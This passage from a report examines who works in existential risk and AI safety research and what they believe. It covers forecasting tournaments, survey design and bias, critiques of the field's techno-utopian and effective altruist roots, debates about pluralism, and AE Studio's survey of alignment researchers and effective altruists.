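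Neither test would show whether the specialists were right, but researchers can check that by comparing forecasts with events. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 to have known answers. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on those questions, and accuracy had almost no correlation with how high people estimated long-run risk to be.

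The specialists did better on AI. Across four measures of progress, they gave an average probability of 25 per cent to what happened, compared with 10 per cent from the superforecasters. For example, they gave an 8.6 per cent chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. But the specialists did worse on two green technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The specialists also overestimated, by more than the superforecasters did, the growth of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They may have expected faster technological change in general, which would explain both their better forecasts on AI and their worse ones on green technology.

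If specialists were more worried only because they knew facts that others had missed, telling people those facts should have narrowed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the tournament had four months to discuss their reasons and incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much. This counts against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, but it doesn't establish selection, since experience can give people good judgement that they can't easily explain.

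### What can an affiliation show?

An affiliation is good evidence of who pays someone and often of what they work on, but much weaker evidence of what they believe. Suppose a foundation with longtermist aims pays for all 40 staff at institute A, 30 of whom are longtermists, and a government pays for 200 staff at institute B, including 50 longtermists. Someone who classified people by their funder would count 40 longtermists, all at A, when there are actually 80, most of them at B.

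Even people inside an organization don't always know what their colleagues believe, and an outsider with only staff lists and grant records would know even less. When critics linked AI Impacts with effective altruism because of its funding, its lead researcher, Katja Grace, told Scientific American that she didn't know what all her colleagues believed about existential risk from AI, but thought their beliefs were more varied than outsiders assumed.

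The funding is still a reason to check the survey for bias. AI Impacts replies that it has had little need to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. It also registered its analysis in advance and published the questions. These steps make it hard to slant the results unnoticed, but they do less to stop a funder from influencing the choice of questions.

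Keyword searches and lists of institutes also miss some people who work on existential risk, such as a lone specialist in a health ministry. If these people have different motives from staff at well-known institutes, even complete data on everyone listed would give the wrong picture of the field.

### How many people are missing from the lists?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many people two lists have missed. Suppose one list has 200 people who attended conferences on catastrophic risk, another has 150 people who received grants for such work, and 30 people are on both. The conference list therefore contains a fifth of the grant recipients. If it also contains a fifth of everyone in the field, the field has 1,000 people:

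200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The lists contain 320 different people between them, so 680 people would be on neither.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that people on one list are no more likely than anyone else to be on the other. But people who go to conferences meet grantmakers there. Suppose the field does have 1,000 people, but 200 of them belong to a close network whose members appear on both lists much more often than the rest.

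| | True number | Conference list | Grant list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the network | 200 | 140 | 110 | 77 |
| Outside the network | 800 | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 80 |

The lists are as long as before, but 80 people are now on both. The estimate falls to 200 × 150 ÷ 80, or 375, just over a third of the true number. Most of the missing people are outside the network, so the error also makes the field look more close-knit than it is.

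Separate calculations for the two groups would give the right answers, 200 and 800. But the estimate of 800 depends on just three outsiders who are on both lists, and one more would lower it to 600.

Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. If one list covered users of an AI safety forum and the other covered negotiators of weapons treaties, they might have only five people in common, and lists of the same lengths as before would give an estimate of 6,000. Failing to match two spellings of one person's name causes the same kind of error. No such calculation can count people who had no chance of being on either list, such as staff on secret government programmes.

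### Wording, social pressure and anonymity

Small changes in a question can have large effects on the answers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are about 70 years apart.

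The format of the question also affected the answers. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the probability for particular years, and their combined answer was 34 years.

Dietterich objected that some questions required people to assume such AI would eventually exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone will ever build it, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if they do. The researcher would put the overall risk at 5 per cent, but the correct answer to the question would be 10 per cent. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction left out how AI would cause it.

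Social pressure can push answers in either direction. A scientist who publicly gives a high probability of extinction may sound like a crank, while someone in an AI safety office who gives a very low one may seem complacent. One person who took the 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett later recalled worrying that high estimates would make the community look odd, even though the survey was probably anonymous. Respondents to Bensinger's survey knew that he was very worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed an audience that had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, was one of the survey's two authors.

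Bensinger's survey, whose published answers were anonymous, produced higher estimates than most that specialists had given publicly under their own names. People may hold back in public, but other anonymous surveys produced much lower estimates, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation.

Anonymity is hard to achieve in such a small field. If a survey asked 160 biosecurity specialists for their gender, their career stage (one of four) and their employer (one of eight), it would divide them into 64 groups with an average of 2.5 people each. Colleagues could easily guess who had given an unpopular answer.

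One solution is to use chance to hide individual answers. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual. If 65 per cent say "yes", about 50 points come from people whose coin landed heads. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 per cent of people would truthfully say "yes". The method makes the estimate less precise. With 160 respondents, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way, twice what it would be if everyone answered directly and honestly.

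### What would a better survey look like?

A better survey would define its population by the work people do, whatever they call it. For example, it might cover everyone who spends at least half their working time trying to prevent a catastrophe that could kill a tenth of humanity. The organisers would collect names from staff pages, publications, grants, government directories and lists of treaty delegates, in several languages. They would record which sources listed each name and use the overlaps to estimate how many people they had missed in each part of the field.

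They would then invite a random sample of people from each area, such as AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear policy, and everyone in the smallest areas. A university or statistical office with no stake in the results would send the invitations, describe the subject only as careers in risk research, and pay people for their time. It would keep the individual answers to itself and publish no figures for groups of fewer than ten.

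Some people would still not reply, so the organisers would need to find out how they differ. Suppose they invite 400 people and 240 answer, half of whom say that the far future is their main reason for doing the work. The organisers choose 40 of the other 160 at random, offer them more money and ask only three questions by phone. If all 40 answer and 30 per cent of them give that reason, the best estimate for the whole group is:

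(240 × 50% + 160 × 30%) ÷ 400 = 42%

If half of the 40 also refused to talk on the phone, the possible range would widen again, but it would still be much narrower than without the calls.

In a more trustworthy survey, respondents would explain in their own words why they do the work before seeing any mention of longtermism or effective altruism. They would then choose between hypothetical dangers that threaten different groups of people, to help check their stated reasons. Questions about probability would treat extinction and disempowerment separately, and each respondent would get a randomly chosen wording. A sceptic and a specialist would write the questions together and publish their planned analysis before seeing any answers.

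The same survey should go to people who have just applied for their first job in the field, whether or not they get one, and everyone should be surveyed again three years later. The organisers would need to keep in touch with those who had left. If many people leave because they have become less worried, a survey of current staff would miss them and make the field's opinion look more settled than it is.

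## Is the community's account of itself accurate?

The community's account of itself is partly accurate. The institutes do work on preventing catastrophe, as they say, but the field gives far more attention to some risks than to others, and some of its leaders admit that parts of it have been unwelcoming to other views. Critics are right that transhumanists and utilitarians shaped its founding ideas, but they have much less evidence about what most researchers believe today. Even people inside the community seem to misjudge one another's opinions.

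### What do the institutes say about themselves?

In March 2024, CSER (2024) published a statement of the community's goals and values with 27 names in support. They included Luke Kemp, a leading critic of the field's founding ideas, Toby Ord, whose work he criticises, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds some of the research. This statement and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's descriptions of its work contain four claims that outsiders can check:

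- The aim is to prevent catastrophe. The 2024 signatories "share a determination to reduce these risks". Baum (2015) told effective altruists that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute develops "practical, effective ways to reduce the risks".
- The work is scholarly and impartial. The signatories write that leaders in the field must maintain "high standards of openness and accountability in process, evidence, and reasoning". None of these texts uses the word "impartial", but Baum called the institute "independent".
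- The field is open to many moral views. The signatories think people make better decisions when they "seek out contrasting views", and the leaders of GCRI, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls itself, want "a pluralistic field".
- The work covers all major risks. CSER's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum* describes GCRI's main project as a framework for "the concurrent study of all the GCRs", meaning global catastrophic risks.

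Some of these are promises or hopes rather than descriptions, but it is still fair to ask whether people live up to them.

| Claim | Judgement |
|---|---|
| The aim is to prevent catastrophe | Supported, but researchers disagree about what counts as a catastrophe |
| The work is scholarly | Supported for the peer-reviewed part, untested for much of the rest |
| The work is impartial | Untested |
| The field is open to many moral views | Supported at some institutes, contradicted for the field as a whole |
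| The work covers all major risks | Supported as the aim of a few institutes, contradicted for the field as a whole |

In most arguments about these claims, people mix up where an idea came from, what an institution says and what its members believe. A hospital founded by nuns might describe itself as open to people of every faith and employ mostly atheists. Its history, its website and a staff survey would give different impressions, and all three could be accurate.

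### Does one school of thought dominate?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that existential risk research relies too heavily on the "techno-utopian approach". Both worked in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They identify three beliefs behind the approach: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which holds that adding happy people makes the world better. Together, these beliefs imply that a technologically advanced civilisation with an enormous number of happy posthumans would be so valuable that almost nothing could matter more than making it possible.

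The main evidence that this approach dominates is the influence of its texts. Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers, which contain the standard definitions of existential risk, had 1,046 citations between them when Cremer and Kemp counted. The best-known popular books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, share much of the same vision, as does a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The few alternative frameworks had far fewer citations, and Cremer and Kemp found that none offered a different definition of existential risk.

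This is good evidence about which texts are influential, but a citation doesn't show agreement. A crop scientist may cite Bostrom only because they need a definition for a paper on famine, and Cremer and Kemp cite him to criticise him. They also describe the approach as an "ideal type", so a text can belong to it without supporting every element. That is a reasonable way to describe a tradition, but it makes the claim of dominance hard to disprove, because a researcher who rejects utilitarianism and transhumanism but uses Ord's definition could still count as part of the approach.

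Cremer and Kemp have a stronger case that these beliefs are unusual in the wider world. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be a smaller group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. However, neither survey was of existential risk researchers, so they can't show how many of those researchers share these beliefs.

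The definitions matter because they affect what researchers try to prevent. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so the term could cover a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Most people who hear that an institute works to prevent catastrophe would not think of such a future. Cremer and Kemp also point out that journalists often mistake Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe for a chance of extinction.

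Ord tries to postpone the question of what humanity should aim for until humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify every threat to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. The reply is convincing for permanent stagnation or a flawed utopia, since people disagree about which futures would be failures. It is less convincing for a nuclear winter or a large asteroid, as Cremer and Kemp accept, because almost nobody would want either. They propose separating research on how likely a catastrophe is from debate about how good or bad its results would be.

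They think the approach also affects policy advice. *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development, although Ord considers AI the greatest risk. They also cite Bostrom's argument that preventing some future disasters might require extreme surveillance, which an authoritarian government could abuse. These examples show that values affect recommendations, but recommendations differ within the field, and many AI safety researchers now want to slow AI development.

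According to Cremer, some colleagues who read drafts replied that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist, or at least wasn't dominant, and that the community was already very diverse. The range of academic work on food, climate and governance gives this reply some support. MacAskill responded publicly by offering to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. There is good evidence that techno-utopian texts supplied the field's main definitions, but nobody has tested whether most of its researchers are techno-utopians.

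### What follows from transhumanist roots?

The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a former longtermist who co-wrote the history of the field's three waves, argue that much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence comes from beliefs rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that movement remain common among people trying to build such AI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

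Their name for these beliefs, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating posthuman minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here refers to a community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason and make decisions.

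*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views. So the paper mainly criticizes the race to build a technology that many existential risk researchers want to delay. Its argument applies to their field only to the extent that they share the builders' assumptions.

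In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres and Gebru, Brennan argues that some people who disagree about AI policy share basic assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would lead to deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will greatly influence the future, and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most policies but agree that citizens should elect their leaders.

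Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these ideas as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and some people work on engineered pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Brennan also argues that the disagreement about priorities is mostly about facts. Ord put the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at about one in a thousand. Someone who cared greatly about future generations should worry about climate change more than most people do, unless they thought other dangers were greater.

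The reply appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine within the effective altruism movement, and like the criticism it relies on examples rather than a count of members. A survey could test whether the ideas form a bundle by asking about each one separately. Suppose 60 per cent of researchers accept each of the seven ideas. If people accept or reject each idea independently, fewer than 3 per cent will hold all seven (0.6 to the seventh power). If the ideas always go together, the figure will be 60 per cent. Nobody seems to have run such a survey of existential risk researchers.

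The transhumanist part of the history is well documented, since Bostrom and other founders wrote openly about their hopes for a posthuman future. That history doesn't show what researchers believe now. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but a doctor who uses their methods in a drug trial doesn't have to share their opinions. A field can still inherit assumptions from its founders, as Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe shows.

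Some of the field's leaders have drawn a lesson from earlier predictions of disaster. The 2024 statement on the Cambridge website mentions experts who insisted that humanity risked "degeneration", and whose campaigns did great harm to people they judged unfit to make their own choices about having children. It also mentions academics who wrongly predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions.

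### Does effective altruism have a public face and a private one?

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) argues that effective altruism has presented itself differently to newcomers and committed members from the beginning. The general public and new recruits heard mostly about giving effectively to help the global poor, while committed members heard more about AI and existential risk. Gleiberman traces the latter agenda to the transhumanists of the early 2000s. On this account, longtermism was "hidden in plain sight" rather than a late change of direction.

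Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's online material without taking part. The analysis covers 4,836 documents, 1,197 of them from three forums, and material from more than 233 organisations. It also traces deleted web pages and flows of money. Gleiberman did not interview members, reasoning that they were coached by their organisations on how to talk to outsiders and would probably be more candid with one another online.

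Toby Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007. Its pledge was originally about fighting poverty, and Bostrom helped make its first logo. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded its first American chapter, talked to journalists about global poverty while writing academic work on existential risk. In 2012, MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and that arguments about existential risk often convinced them later.

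These examples show that several leaders took existential risk seriously long before most of the public noticed, but they don't establish a plan to conceal it. A person can sincerely care about both poverty and extinction and still talk to a newspaper about poverty because readers will understand it more easily. MacAskill says longtermism didn't appeal to him at first and that he took a long time to accept it. 80,000 Hours has put AI and other existential risks at or near the top of its public list of problems since 2016. Brennan points out in a reply to Torres that most social movements advise members on how to talk to journalists and try to avoid putting people off.

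The documents are better evidence about leaders than about members, because Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and committed members and to posts that moderators had recommended. Gleiberman also defines the movement's real aims as those of the people who founded, lead and fund it. A survey in which most members preferred fighting poverty would therefore not count against the argument, because those members would not belong to that group.

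Gleiberman is careful about this distinction, accepts that even leaders disagree with one another, and has "no doubt" that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good. So there is evidence that the movement's early public image differed from many leaders' interests, but it doesn't show how many members knew or minded. The criticism also applies much less to existential risk institutes, which are usually named for their purpose.

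### Who decides what counts as good evidence?

Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the AI safety community's ways of recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other.

A student might read a forum on a career adviser's suggestion, find a forecast there that powerful AI is close, and enter a competition for ideas about controlling it. A winning entry might lead to a grant, and the resulting paper might appear on the next student's reading list. Each step is reasonable, but if the same people write the forecasts, judge the competition and award the grant, a mistaken assumption could pass through every stage without anyone outside the community checking it.

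According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers escaped some of academia's baggage by building their own intellectual institutions, but perhaps gave up some of its strengths too. Avoiding that baggage can be important in a subject that changes within months, since a forum post can attract detailed criticism on the day it appears, long before a journal has found its first reviewer.

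When the company AE Studio invited alignment researchers to comment on their field, its staff reported that many described it as small, insular and too dependent on a few thought leaders. Respondents also worried that the field lacks ways to correct mistakes and measure whether research is useful. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the comments, so the summary is only a rough guide to how common these worries are.

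The community has therefore built many of its own institutions, but that alone doesn't make its standards lower. To test whether they are, reviewers from several disciplines could look for errors in a random selection of forum posts and journal papers with the authors' names removed. A later check could compare how well the main findings held up. Until somebody does this, it is fair to call much of the field's academic work scholarly, but not to assume that everything it publishes elsewhere meets or falls short of that standard.

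The researchers' impartiality is harder to judge. The field depends on a few donors, and some researchers fear losing funding, but neither fact shows how often anyone has changed a conclusion.

### Is the field open to other moral views?

In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on this question. Eighteen attendees then signed Futerman and colleagues' *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). They wrote that the field "has not yet achieved this necessary pluralism" and promised to help bring it about. They argued that the evidence about many existential risks is too thin to justify letting any single method or set of assumptions dominate. They also wanted decisions about which approaches to support spread across the community rather than left to a few people and funders.

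The signatories were a varied group that included Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at Bostrom's institute; SJ Beard, who co-wrote the history of the three waves; and Florian Jehn, who later led the literature review that mapped who publishes in the field. They admitted that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict, and require the most influential people to give up some power.

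When Gideon Futerman, the principal author, posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers were sceptical. One argued that calls for diversity there usually meant moving effective altruism towards left-wing causes, and that nobody wanted more of every kind of view. This reader asked for criteria for which views to include, arguing that a community that welcomed all popular opinions would have to include homophobes. Another wanted the authors to list the neglected ideas they had in mind.

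Futerman replied that the statement was about existential risk studies, not effective altruism, and that a pluralistic community could still exclude racists. He suggested approaches such as methods from disaster research that focus on how vulnerable a society is, and a political philosophy of existential risk that draws on the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. The critic was right that the statement didn't explain where openness should stop, but that doesn't answer the statement's central complaint that research with a different starting point gets too little support.

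One commenter who seemed to know the Cambridge centre well wrote that it was meant to have room for unconventional approaches, but that only a minority there favoured the activist approach that many outsiders associate with it. The commenter said this minority had an "outsized external footprint" and could crowd out quieter people who disagreed. If so, someone who judged the centre by its most public critics of effective altruism would get the wrong impression of its staff.

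GCRI gives a similarly mixed account. Its leaders admit that researchers on global catastrophic risk, themselves included, have often embraced utilitarianism, and that some people have found parts of the field unwelcoming. As evidence of openness, they cite a paper by their colleague Andrea Owe, who argues that humanity should avoid catastrophe so that it can one day spread thriving ecosystems across the universe, because nature's flourishing matters in its own right. They knew of only one earlier study of global catastrophic risk that took this ethical position. Elsewhere, GCRI acknowledges that its team "lacks demographic diversity".

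Oxford's Global Priorities Institute also published strong criticism of an argument longtermists often use. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) challenged the idea that people who think existential risk is high should see greater value in reducing it. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century and humanity survives this one, it can expect to get through another four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds 0.01 × 5 (this century plus the next four), or 0.05 centuries, to humanity's expected future. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, the same cut adds 0.01 × 100, or one century, which is 20 times as much.

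A longtermist could reply that the risk will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad, who also signed the pluralism statement, was a researcher at the institute and published his argument there. This is clear evidence that some parts of the field tolerate disagreement about basic assumptions, but it can't show whether a less established researcher, or one who made a more political criticism, would be treated the same way.

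The 2024 statement is weaker evidence, even though Kemp, Ord and Tallinn all supported it. They could agree that everyone should have a say in how society responds to threats, because the text doesn't settle who should decide which research to fund or whether to delay advanced AI.

### Does it cover all major risks?

A few institutes try to study all the major risks together, but most of the field's full-time staff work on AI, and nuclear war is largely missing from the literature that uses the field's own terms. This focus may be reasonable, since a small field may do more good elsewhere if many experts already study nuclear weapons. Even so, public descriptions of the field should make clear that its coverage is uneven.

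Cremer and Kemp think the gaps also come from a poor method: researchers ask whether each hazard could kill everyone by itself. On that test, climate change can look unimportant. They would ask instead how much it adds to the total danger, for instance by causing food shortages that make a war more likely. They also worry that speculative dangers have an advantage, because nobody can yet rule out the stories people tell about them.

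The term "AI safety" creates a similar problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they argue that this is in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field often talk about their work. Someone who studies unfair hiring software would qualify under the simple definition, but may not think of themselves as an AI safety researcher or appear on a list of them.

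### What did the AE Studio survey find?

In early 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and the Effective Altruism Forum. The researchers were supposed to have grant funding for alignment work. The effective altruists were supposed to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause and not work on technical alignment.

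| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 84% | 60% |
| Typical age | Under 30 | Over 30 |
| Involved for two years or more | About 40% | About 65% |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |

The effective altruists and the alignment researchers both scored higher than the general population on openness to new experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). The effective altruists were more agreeable and conscientious than the alignment researchers. Fewer than 15 per cent of either group had a strong taste for risk.

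AE Studio also measured three "moral foundations", or kinds of values people rely on in moral judgements. Both groups scored low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority and custom, and high on compassion. The effective altruists scored higher than the alignment researchers on compassion, but lower on liberty, which covers personal freedom and resistance to government control. Even so, more than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers supported a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development.

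These results don't fit well with the idea of a single ideology, since people in the two groups differ in politics and values as well as in their work. The results can't show how many respondents were transhumanists or utilitarians. AE Studio also found that more than 70 per cent of the combined sample were very willing to wait for a larger reward, and linked this to longtermism. But the test measured choices between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later, and someone can be patient with their own money without caring about people in the far future.

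The company asked respondents for their own views and then for their predictions of what their community as a whole believed.

| Group and topic | Predicted view | Actual view |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists: most promising causes | AI and other existential risks | Global health, animal welfare, and work on choosing causes and giving effectively |
| Effective altruists: longtermist causes should be the main focus | More than 40% would agree | About 25% agreed |
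| Alignment researchers: most promising research | Testing AI systems and studying how they work inside | The same |
| Alignment researchers: AGI within five years | Most would expect it | Most did not expect it |
| Alignment researchers: improving AI's abilities is incompatible with alignment work | Most would agree | Most disagreed |

The effective altruists also thought their community valued high intelligence about 2.5 times as much as it does, and they underestimated how much it values hard work and cooperation. Alignment researchers thought the field was not on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, but they were more hopeful about making significant progress by then than they expected their colleagues to be.

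### Did effective altruists really misjudge their community?

On a five-point scale, the effective altruists predicted an average rating of 4.43 for how promising AI and existential risk were, but the actual average was 3.84. Leaving out people who work on technical alignment may explain some of this gap, but it can't easily explain all of it. Even if everyone excluded had given the top rating, they would have to make up about half of the active movement to raise the average to 4.43.

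AE Studio's sample may also have had more than its share of animal advocates. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent and listed the choices of 164 effective altruists. About half of them (81) chose animal charities, and only 22 chose groups or funds that mainly work on catastrophic risks. In the much larger 2024 survey of the movement, respondents wanted only about a quarter of resources to go to animals, though choosing a charity for one donation isn't the same as stating a general priority.

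A researcher who works on the larger survey objected to AE Studio's original headline that effective altruists had "lukewarm" views about longtermism. In that survey, AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities among more than 500 people who worked at effective altruist organisations, and among about 800 whose jobs directly served one of the movement's causes. The researcher thought the movement was divided, with its more engaged members favouring longtermist causes.

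AE Studio replied that the two surveys asked different questions. Its respondents rated how "promising" each cause was, while the larger survey asked which causes should get more resources. Someone might call a small, new field promising but still want most of the money to go elsewhere. The company stood by its results but accepted that the larger survey was a better guide for acting on priorities. It also changed the headline to say that effective altruists were "not collectively aligned" about longtermism.

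The larger survey is more convincing on this point because its samples of engaged members are bigger and its question is clearer. The respondents' predictions may therefore have been less mistaken than they look. The respondents described the most engaged members fairly well, but exaggerated AI risk's lead in the movement as a whole, where it was about as popular as global health.

One respondent to the alignment survey commented on the results that they had heard about it through AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and had taken part partly to earn it the $40 donation. AI Safety Camp received more of these donations than any other organisation. The same respondent calculated that about 55 per cent of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75 per cent of those who had not. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of the sample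 had funding and that only seven people said they were involved with the programme. Still, the survey probably reflects the views of a young and fairly inexperienced group more than those of senior researchers.

### Why might everyone get the membership wrong?

Most people learn about a community from its most visible members. Imagine a forum with 100 users, where 20 longtermists write ten posts each per year and the other 80 users write one each. Longtermists would write 200 of the 280 posts, or 71 per cent, so even a newcomer who read every post would overestimate their share of the users.

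Leaders spend much of their time with staff at the main organisations, who are more likely than casual members to favour work on AI. Funders mostly hear from grant applicants, who have a reason to describe their work in terms the funder likes. A pandemic researcher who cares mainly about people alive today may write about humanity's long-term future in one application and about hospital beds in the next.

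Funding can also mislead members about what the community thinks. AE Studio found that the causes receiving the most money matched effective altruists' predictions of the community's views better than its actual views. Members may have assumed that the biggest grants reflected what the community wanted, when they mainly reflected the judgement of a few donors.

Critics have a similar problem, because they usually study influential texts and leaders. This is a good way to learn who has power, but it doesn't reliably show how many people hold a belief. People may make the opposite error about the Cambridge centre if its most vocal dissenters make their views seem more common than they are.

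Alignment researchers probably predicted their colleagues' research priorities so well because those priorities are easy to see in papers, job advertisements and published reviews of the field. Colleagues' private expectations about AGI are much harder to see. AE Studio recommends that communities regularly compare what members believe with what they think other members believe. It would be worth asking funders and critics to make the same predictions before they see the results.
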